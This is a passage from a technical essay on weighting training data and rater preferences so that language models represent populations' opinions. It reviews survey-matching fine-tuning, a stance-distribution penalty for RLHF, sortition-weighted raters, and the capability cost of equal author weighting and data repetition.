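Before training, the smallest model did barely better on the Pew questions than giving every option the same probability, which would produce a distance of 0.178. A fresh sample of the same respondents would have a distance of 0.031, about as close as any prediction could get. For the two smaller Llama or Mistral models, fine-tuning closed roughly 40 to 50% of the gap between their starting distance and that limit. It worked nearly as well for age groups absent from the training data. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much survey data would bring Mistral 7B's distance down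 to 0.07, still more than twice the limit.

Models trained to match a population's spread of opinion generalize less well to new questions than to new populations. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on the World Values Survey and scored how well they matched the real responses from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. Training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.650 to 0.881 on familiar questions for African countries left out of training, but only from 0.585 to 0.777 on new questions about familiar countries.

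Most of that improvement came from learning how survey answers generally spread out, rather than how they differ by country. When the researchers substituted a random country's name, the fine-tuned model still averaged 0.786 across the tests, compared with 0.823 with the right country and 0.613 before training. Its predictions also varied less between countries than people's answers do, which is a drawback for representing national minorities in a global model.

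*Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same kind of fine-tuning on four models, with less encouraging results. On 1,191 new questions, the Jensen–Shannon distance fell from 0.327 to 0.217 for Mistral 7B but rose from 0.394 to 0.539 for Qwen2.5 7B. The paper's own method uses no survey answers. It builds demographic groups from public statistics, has a model write several viewpoints for each group, and averages the answers those viewpoints lead to. With this method, the distance was between 0.270 and 0.292 for all four models, which was more consistent than fine-tuning but worse than the best fine-tuned result. Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better than weighting groups by population, apparently because the model's errors were larger for the bigger groups.

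It is also doubtful whether learning to predict polls changes how a model talks. Jo fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on survey questions and cut its average distance from the survey results on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Flattening the model's probabilities, which teaches it nothing about opinion, would have achieved more than half of that gain. Fine-tuning did not discernibly change the model's free-form answers, including those about the death penalty and universal healthcare, but its accuracy fell in nearly all of the 15 exam subjects that Jo plotted. Training only on answer letters may therefore leave a chatbot's default opinions unchanged and still make it worse at exams.

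For Spectrum Tuning, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues gathered a wider range of material, with more than 90 tasks on which people differ or many answers are valid, including some with free-text answers. The model reads a description of a task followed by several answers in random order, and learns to predict each answer from those before it. On the seven held-out datasets, the method matched people's answers better than the base model in 10 of 21 comparisons, equally well in 10 and worse in one. General ability stayed close to the base model's and was generally below the instruction-tuned model's. The researchers suspect that giving the single best chat answer and matching a distribution may conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models for the two.

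### Adding a penalty during reinforcement learning

Dierking and colleagues try to get both from one model. Their method, stance-distribution matching, keeps the ordinary RLHF objective and subtracts a penalty when the mix of views in the model's answers departs from a target:

maximise: average reward − (1/β) · KL(π‖π_base) − (1/η) · KL(p‖q)

Here p is the share of answers expressing each view, q is the target share, and a smaller η makes the penalty stronger. They prove that the ideal solution changes only how often each view appears, not how the model expresses it. The share of view s is proportional to

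p_RLHF(s)^(1 − α) · q(s)^α, where α = β / (β + η)

In the example above, RLHF turned an even split into 99 to 1. With an even target and η set to 1, the split would be about 55 to 45. The rewarded view keeps a small advantage, but the other view doesn't disappear, however large β becomes.

A second language model must identify which questions involve the value at issue and rate each answer's stance from 1 to 7. In two preliminary runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 and from 1.12 to 0.67. On the separately rewarded values, training still raised the preferred side's share from 43% to 97% in one run and from 82% to 91% in the other. In the second run, the match improved mainly because fewer answers were neutral. The target distributions were also invented, so nobody has yet shown that the method can reproduce real survey results.

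The practical version pools answers across questions, which weakens the guarantee. If the target is an even split, a model could favour individual freedom on every question about work and the community on every question about family. The total would match the target, but nobody asking about work would ever get an answer that favours the community.

### Choosing raters as if for a citizens' assembly

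Developers who collect ratings usually know who supplied them, so they can equalise influence much more easily than with text from the web. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow the method organisers use to select citizens' assemblies. Software draws a panel of raters by lottery, subject to quotas for traits such as age, education and religion. The developer can train on that panel's ratings alone, or keep everyone's ratings and weight each rater by their chance of selection.

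Say a pool has 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates, and a panel of ten must have five of each. A graduate's chance is 5/80 and a non-graduate's is 5/20, so each non-graduate gets four times the weight. The loss is

L = Σ_i (π_i / k) · L_i

where π_i is rater i's chance of selection, k is the size of the panel and L_i is the average loss on that rater's comparisons. As in the author-balanced loss, averaging within each person first stops anyone from gaining influence by rating more.

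The researchers applied this to 1,394 raters, with quotas for the US adult population. An AI judge then compared the resulting models' answers using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The weighted model beat one trained on all the ratings without weights in 52.0% of comparisons, and the model trained on a single panel of 145 people beat it in 61.8%. The first margin is small and reflects two changes, because the unweighted model also gave more influence to people who submitted more ratings. The second is harder to interpret because the weights reproduce the average over all possible panels, and this was a single panel with only 56 members in the United States.

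A representative panel also doesn't give a representative spread of answers. If the panel splits 60 to 40, preference training can still push the model almost entirely towards the majority's view. Sortition, or choosing the panel by lot, only changes who chooses the default, so a developer who wants both views to appear would still need something like the stance penalty.

### Errors, populations and random answers

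If a fifth of the public believes a false claim about vaccines, a model that matches the public will assert it in a fifth of its answers on the subject. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues accept that proportional matching would reproduce harmful views, and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. If three answers had shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, ruling out the third would raise the other two to 62.5% and 37.5%. But their definition of "reasonable" includes answers that large parts of the population agree with, so a popular error might count as reasonable. It seems better to exclude questions with a verifiable answer from the matching and train the model to answer them correctly. For the remaining questions, someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and that person has considerable power on contested moral issues.

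Someone must also choose which population the model should match. A chatbot with users in 100 countries could match opinion across the world, in each user's country or among its own customers, and each choice would produce different answers. Defenders of this approach can reply that every model already reflects some population, which under token weighting is the people who wrote the most, and that naming the population lets people object to the choice.

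A model can match a population's overall opinion while misrepresenting every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% and 20% favour some option. A model that swaps the two figures gets the overall 50% right but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Checking each group separately would expose this error, but the results are less reliable for groups with few respondents. In the data that Suh and colleagues used, resampling the same people moved the results by 0.013 for Americans aged 65 and over and by 0.043 for those who had not finished high school.

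The objection I find most persuasive is that each user sees one answer, not the distribution. If a random member of the public asks the education question, a model that always says "a top priority" agrees with them 53.8% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as the public does agrees only 41.3% of the time (the sum of the squared shares), and it could contradict itself if they asked twice.

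When a user asks for advice, the model can make better use of the survey by describing the disagreement in a single answer. For instance, it could say that about half of Americans call education spending a top priority and about a third call it important but less urgent. If the user then states their own view, the model should take it into account. Random variation is more useful when someone wants many outputs, such as when piloting a questionnaire or inventing characters. On 22 tasks with many valid answers, 100 attempts by the instruction-tuned Gemma model produced about 6 different valid answers, while the version with Spectrum Tuning produced about 40.

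## Measuring what equal weighting changed and what it cost

A developer who has trained a model with equal author weights needs a second model, trained the ordinary way, to compare it with. The developer can then measure whether the weights changed the model's behaviour and how much they reduced its ability.

### A fair comparison

A fair comparison keeps the model, the computing budget and the candidate text (the corpus before any weighting) the same, and changes only the weights. It requires training at least three models: one with token weights, one with a contribution cap and one with author-balanced weights. Every model should train on the same number of tokens, even if some have to repeat parts of the text.

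In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on web corpora. They trained identical 3-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora, then extended the best two runs to 1 trillion tokens. The winner led by 1.82 points at 200 billion tokens and 1.95 at 1 trillion, so the early result held up.

Using identical settings can still bias a comparison against a model trained on repeated text. Weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising, matters more when text repeats. Fang and colleagues trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens, using either all distinct text or ten passes over a tenth as much. With the usual weight decay, the ten-pass model scored 0.489 on a set of 22 tasks. Doubling the weight decay raised this to 0.523, while the single-pass model did best with the usual setting, at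 0.550. Keeping the usual setting for both would therefore make the harm from repetition look more than twice as large. Developers should tune each weighting separately, with the same number of trials.

Chance also affects the result, so each version needs several runs. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, Wang and Kanamori (2026) compared two training plans in six pairs of runs, then repeated the comparison with six new pairs. The same plan did better in all twelve pairs, which is much more convincing than one run of each.

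The developer should set test text aside before calculating any weights. Some should be new documents by authors who are in the training data, and some should be by authors who aren't, because a person who wrote a single page can't supply both training and test text.

### What to measure

Test loss needs to be averaged in the same ways as in the training objectives: over all tokens, over authors (counting each author equally), and within each group to find the group with the highest loss.

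The table applies these to the invented corpus of 1,100 authors, with made-up losses for two models.

| Loss on test text | Token-weighted model | Author-balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 prolific authors | 2.60 | 2.70 |
| 90 middling authors | 2.80 | 2.82 |
| 1,000 occasional authors | 3.00 | 2.94 |
| Token average | 2.73 | 2.78 |
| Author average | 2.98 | 2.93 |

Each model has the lower loss on the average that its training was meant to reduce, so a developer could make either model look better by publishing only one average. When the groups are the tiers, the author-balanced model also has the lower worst-group loss, but grouping authors by dialect or region could change that result.

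The token average is less certain than you would expect from 100 million tokens, because ten people wrote half of them. The developer should resample whole authors rather than tokens to get a realistic margin of error.

The developer can report excess loss or a loss ratio to allow for text that is hard for any model to predict. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024) divides the loss on each language family by the loss of a model trained only on that family. Most authors haven't written enough to train such a model.

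Evaluations should include standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding as well as losses. In the multilingual experiments described earlier, English test scores fell by about seven points while the loss on English text barely changed.

The developer also has to test default answers directly because, by the bound for an ideal predictor, a change of weights can reverse an answer while adding less than 0.002 nats per token to the average loss. One way is to collect questions on which authors in the corpus disagree, label a sample of documents by the side they take, and measure each side's share of tokens and of authors. The developer then asks each model the questions in several neutral wordings and records the probability of each answer. If equal weighting worked, these probabilities should move from the token shares towards the author shares. The test is worth repeating after post-training,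 which can erase the difference.

### Why equal weight is not equal influence

Equal weights make each author's text count the same in the training loss. Authors can still differ in how much they affect the model's answers, because people who write similar things push the parameters in similar directions, and their effects add up.

In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) calculated the gradient, which is the direction in which training on a text pushes a model's weights, for 1,000 educational web pages and altered versions of them, including translations into Chinese, French and German. In weak models, the gradients for a page and its translation were often no more alike than those for two unrelated English pages. In stronger models, the two gradients were consistently more alike. Two people who make the same point in different words may therefore reinforce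 each other more as models improve.

Suppose k authors push equally hard, and ρ is the average similarity between any two of their pushes, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The length of their combined push is

√(k + k(k − 1)ρ)

For 100 authors, this is 10 times one author's push if ρ is 0, 33 times if ρ is 0.1 and 71 times if ρ is 0.5. All three sets of authors have the same total weight in the loss.

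This can be fair, since one person, one vote implies that a view held independently by 100 people should count 100 times. That weight is harder to defend if all 100 took the view from one press release.

Redundancy also reduces how much a model can learn from a corpus. Kazdan and colleagues estimate that n documents are worth only

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1) / K)

independent ones, where K is the effective number of distinct meanings, calculated in the same way as the effective number of authors. Suppose 10,000 documents express 1,000 ideas equally often. They are worth about 5,000 independent documents if documents with the same idea have a similarity of 0.1, and about 1,700 if it is 0.5. The formula rests on a simplified picture of gradients, and the researchers tested the harm to training with exact copies because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise paraphrases.

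A developer can measure overlap between prolific authors by training a small model on each one and comparing how well it predicts the others' work. *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (Stropkay, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for eight novelists, using 643,041 tokens from each, and tested every model on a held-out book by each novelist. The model trained on a book's own author always predicted it best. The models trained on L. Frank Baum and Ruth Plumly Thompson, who both wrote *Oz* books, each predicted the other novelist's work relatively well, while those trained on Jane Austen and Thompson did so badly.

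Part of this overlap is subject matter. When the researchers hid function words, such as "the" and "of", the models still learned reliable differences for six of the eight authors. The method also needs a lot of text, so overlap among occasional authors would have to be measured for groups of them. Each occasional author in the invented corpus wrote 14,000 tokens, about 2% of what each novelist supplied.

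### Leaving people out

The most direct test of influence is to train the model again without someone's text. If P(y|x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x, the influence of author a on that answer is

P(y|x) after training on everyone − P(y|x) after training on everyone except a

The developer trains both models on the same number of tokens, so that the second doesn't get less training, and repeats both runs with several random seeds.

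In the earlier example, the ten prolific authors and one of the ninety middling ones write "soda", and everyone else writes "pop". An ideal model would give "soda" these probabilities.

| Authors left out | Token weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50.4% | 1.0% |
| One prolific author | 47.8% | 0.9% |
| All ten prolific authors | 0.8% | 0.1% |

Under token weights, leaving out one prolific author lowers the figure by 2.6 percentage points. Leaving out all ten lowers it by 49.6 points, nearly twice the 26 points expected from multiplying the single-author effect by ten, because when only one is missing, the other nine make up for much of the loss. Testing authors one at a time can therefore badly understate the influence of a group that agrees. At the lowest temperature, though, leaving out a single prolific author would switch the model's answer from "soda" to "pop".

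An author's influence can be estimated by training many small models, leaving a random half of the authors out of each, and comparing the models that included that author with those that didn't. This would take less compute than retraining once for each of 1,100 authors, where noise would obscure most of the results. If the probability of an answer has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs, 200 models would give each author's estimate a standard error of about 0.28 points. Under equal weights, an author holds 0.09% of the total weight and might move an answer by about 0.09 points, so detecting that effect reliably would take around 18,000 models. For occasional authors, it is more practical to leave out groups of 50 or 100 who share a view, region or dialect.

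### What the example corpus would cost

Suppose the developer has a budget of 100 million training tokens, the size of the invented corpus. Equal weights allot each of the 1,100 authors about 90,900 tokens. An occasional author wrote only 14,000, so the model trains on that person's text about 6.5 times. A prolific author wrote 5 million, so the model uses under 2% of their text. Over the whole run, the model trains on about 23 million different tokens of text instead of 100 million.

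Multiplying losses avoids the repetition but makes training noisier, as described earlier. Statisticians summarise the noise with the effective sample size,

(Σ_i w_i)² / Σ_i w_i²

where w_i is the weight on token i. If all the weights are equal, the result is the actual number of tokens. In the invented corpus it is about 17 million for equal author weights (α = 0) and 35 million for α = 0.5. The weighted average over 100 million tokens is then about as noisy as a plain average over 17 or 35 million, assuming that tokens are independent. They aren't, since neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so the figures are better for comparing weightings than for predicting a model's loss.

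The table compares several weightings. The repetition figures apply if the developer changes the sampling, and the last column applies if the developer multiplies the losses instead.

| Weighting | Effective number of authors | Passes over an occasional author's text | Share of a prolific author's text used | Different tokens used | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token weights | 38 | 1 | 100% | 100 million | 100 million |
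| α = 0.7 | 135 | 2.8 | 48% | 74 million | 63 million |
| Cap of 400,000 tokens | 180 | 1.9 | 15% | 57 million | 58 million |
| α = 0.5 | 390 | 4.3 | 23% | 54 million | 35 million |
| Equal, but at most 4 passes | 445 | 4 | 9% | 54 million | 37 million |
| Equal (α = 0) | 1,100 | 6.5 | 1.8% | 23 million | 17 million |

Under the cap, the developer limits each prolific author's weight but draws new passages from their work throughout the run. In the row with at most four passes, each occasional author gets 56,000 tokens and the other authors share the remainder equally. This allocation gives a slightly higher effective number of authors and effective sample size than α = 0.5.

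Limiting the number of passes over each author's text matters much more in a real corpus, where many people have posted only one comment. At 90,900 tokens per author, the model would train on a 100-token comment 909 times. The number of passes also rises with the length of training, so doubling the budget to 200 million tokens would raise the passes over an occasional author's text from 6.5 to 13.

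### What repetition does to a model

For several years, developers relied on a 2023 rule of thumb for repeating training data. As Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) recount in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Muennighoff and colleagues repeated an entire dataset and found that about four passes worked almost as well as new text. Further passes remained useful until about 16 and stopped helping at around 40. Their formula gave each further pass less value, but never negative value.

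Experiments in 2026 show when repetition becomes harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained hundreds of models on between 50 million and 6 billion different tokens, with up to 16 passes. They compared each model's loss with the loss expected if all the repeated text had been new. In its simplest form, their estimate of the difference is

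penalty = c · (passes − 1) · (parameters / different tokens)

where c is a constant fitted to the results. Larger models and smaller datasets therefore suffer more. A more detailed version fits better, and in that version the harm grows faster than the number of passes. Raising the weight decay to ten times the usual strength cut c by about 70%.

The new formula also gave better training plans. For one compute budget and 500 million different tokens, the 2023 formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes over the data, which reached a perplexity of 19.34. With the same compute, the new formula gave a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes, which reached 17.73.

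The share of training text that repeats also matters. Sedova and colleagues mixed a small collection, such as 50 million tokens of German, with English text that never repeated. In over 2,000 runs, the best number of passes over the small collection rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. The new English text seems to have kept the models from overfitting the German.

Equal author weights offer much less of this protection. In the invented corpus, they would make the 14 million tokens by occasional authors 91% of training. Wang and Kanamori's experiments are closer to this case, because a collection of 100 million tokens supplied 80% of their training text. Their 520-million-parameter models did best with 8 passes over medical papers and 12 over court opinions. On a collection of mathematical and scientific text, cutting the passes from 16 to 8 halved the length of training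 and lowered the loss by about 0.5 nats. Because more passes also meant longer training, these experiments show when to stop training but don't show how repeated text compares with new text.

The harm can also peak and then decline as documents are repeated more often. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* kept repeated documents at 10% of training and varied how many times each one appeared. A model with 344 million parameters did worst at about 155 appearances, where it was only as good as one trained on new text with two thirds of the computation. A model with 34 million parameters did worst at about 1,400. Repeating a tiny set even more often did less damage, presumably because there was less to memorise. The fitted trend would put the worst point at about 8 appearances for a model with 7 billion parameters, but that model is 20 times the size of the largest tested, and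 the paper warns against using the trend for exact predictions at very large sizes.

| Share of training that repeats | Largest model | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12.6 billion parameters | Score of 0.550 with one pass, 0.539 with 5 and 0.523 with 10 | Fang and colleagues |
| 80% | 520 million | Best at 8 to 12 passes | Wang and Kanamori |
| Varied, mixed with new text | 805 million | Best at up to 15 to 20 passes | Sedova and colleagues |
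| 10% | 344 million | Worst at about 155 passes | *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* |

Together these results suggest that up to about four passes do little harm, that five to ten do noticeable but moderate harm, and that beyond about ten the outcome depends heavily on model size and on how much new text is mixed with the repeats. The 6.5 passes in the invented corpus fall in the moderate range. The 909 passes over a short comment are far above it, and a developer should avoid them.

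The findings apply to pretraining. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for fine-tuning on long worked solutions, where many passes over a few examples beat one pass over many for the same number of training steps.

### Whether the lost text was better

Equal weighting also changes which text the model learns from. If ordinary weights favour better writing, equalising them could lower the quality and variety of the training text.

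Uneven weights can help. The developers of Olmo 3 compared plain filtering with the graded repetition described earlier by training models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Plain filtering uses every document above a quality cut-off equally often. The table gives losses on correct answers in bits per byte, where lower is better.

| Text kept | Average passes | General questions | Mathematics | Code |
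|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 1.1 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Best 30% | 1.8 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Best 10% | 5.6 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Best 5% | 11.1 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Best 60%, graded | Up to 7 for the best | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

Graded repetition beat every cut-off on all three kinds of task. Fang and colleagues also found that, with suitable weight decay, ten passes over the best tenth of a web corpus beat one pass over the whole corpus. In their experiment on copied documents, removing the copies before choosing text at random lowered the MMLU score from 42.2 to 28.5. In the CuraWeb experiments, scores also fell when uniform sampling replaced a method that favours useful and unusual documents.

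Selecting too little text can make a model worse. When Sedova and colleagues trained on the top 1% of a web corpus together with unfiltered text, the small selection soon repeated too often. After 30 billion tokens, the loss on high-quality test text was 2.80, compared with 2.33 when they used a broader band from the top 10%.

All these experiments ranked documents, not authors, so they don't show that prolific authors write better. The Korean news comments described earlier suggest that prolific authors write worse on some sites. A developer can combine equal influence with a preference for quality by choosing authors with equal probability and then favouring each one's best documents. In the invented corpus, equal weighting uses under 2% of a prolific author's text, so the developer could keep only the best of it. But an occasional author's few pages leave almost nothing to choose from,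 and a low quality score may reflect a dialect or an informal style. Separating the effect of equal weighting from that of favouring good documents would require a comparison with a token-weighted model trained with the same preference.

### The comparison nobody has run

Researchers have measured several drawbacks relevant to equal weighting, but each in a different setting: repeating text, giving small languages more weight, capping email senders and arXiv authors, and removing more copies from FineWeb.

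How much equal author weights in pretraining reduce model performance can still only be inferred from these results. Applying Fang and colleagues' figures to 6.5 passes suggests a drop of one to three points on their 100-point scale, but their smallest dataset had about 25 billion different tokens, and they repeated every document equally often. The multilingual results probably overstate the effect on loss, for the reasons given earlier. The effective sample size can be calculated exactly, but nobody has shown how well it predicts the ability of a model trained with author weights.

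No published study has pretrained the same language model on the same candidate text with token weights, with a cap and with author-balanced weights, and then compared the results on token-averaged loss, author-averaged loss, test scores and default answers. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* has the closest comparison of weightings. It tested equal, proportional and intermediate weights for five language families, rather than for authors, in a model with 85 million parameters.

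A first version of the missing experiment, using the Stack Exchange posts suggested earlier, would take little compute. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so one run with 350 million parameters and 7 billion tokens needs about 1.5 × 10^19 operations. Six runs for each of five weightings would take roughly 300 hours in total on one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, if it ran at 40% of its top speed.

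One of the five versions should be a control for repetition. It would use token weights on a random part of the corpus, sized so that the model trains on the same number of different tokens as the author-balanced model. If both models do equally badly on capability tests, the loss in capability probably comes from repetition, and limiting the number of passes should reduce it. If the author-balanced model does worse, the prolific authors' text probably contained something useful that the other authors' text could not replace.
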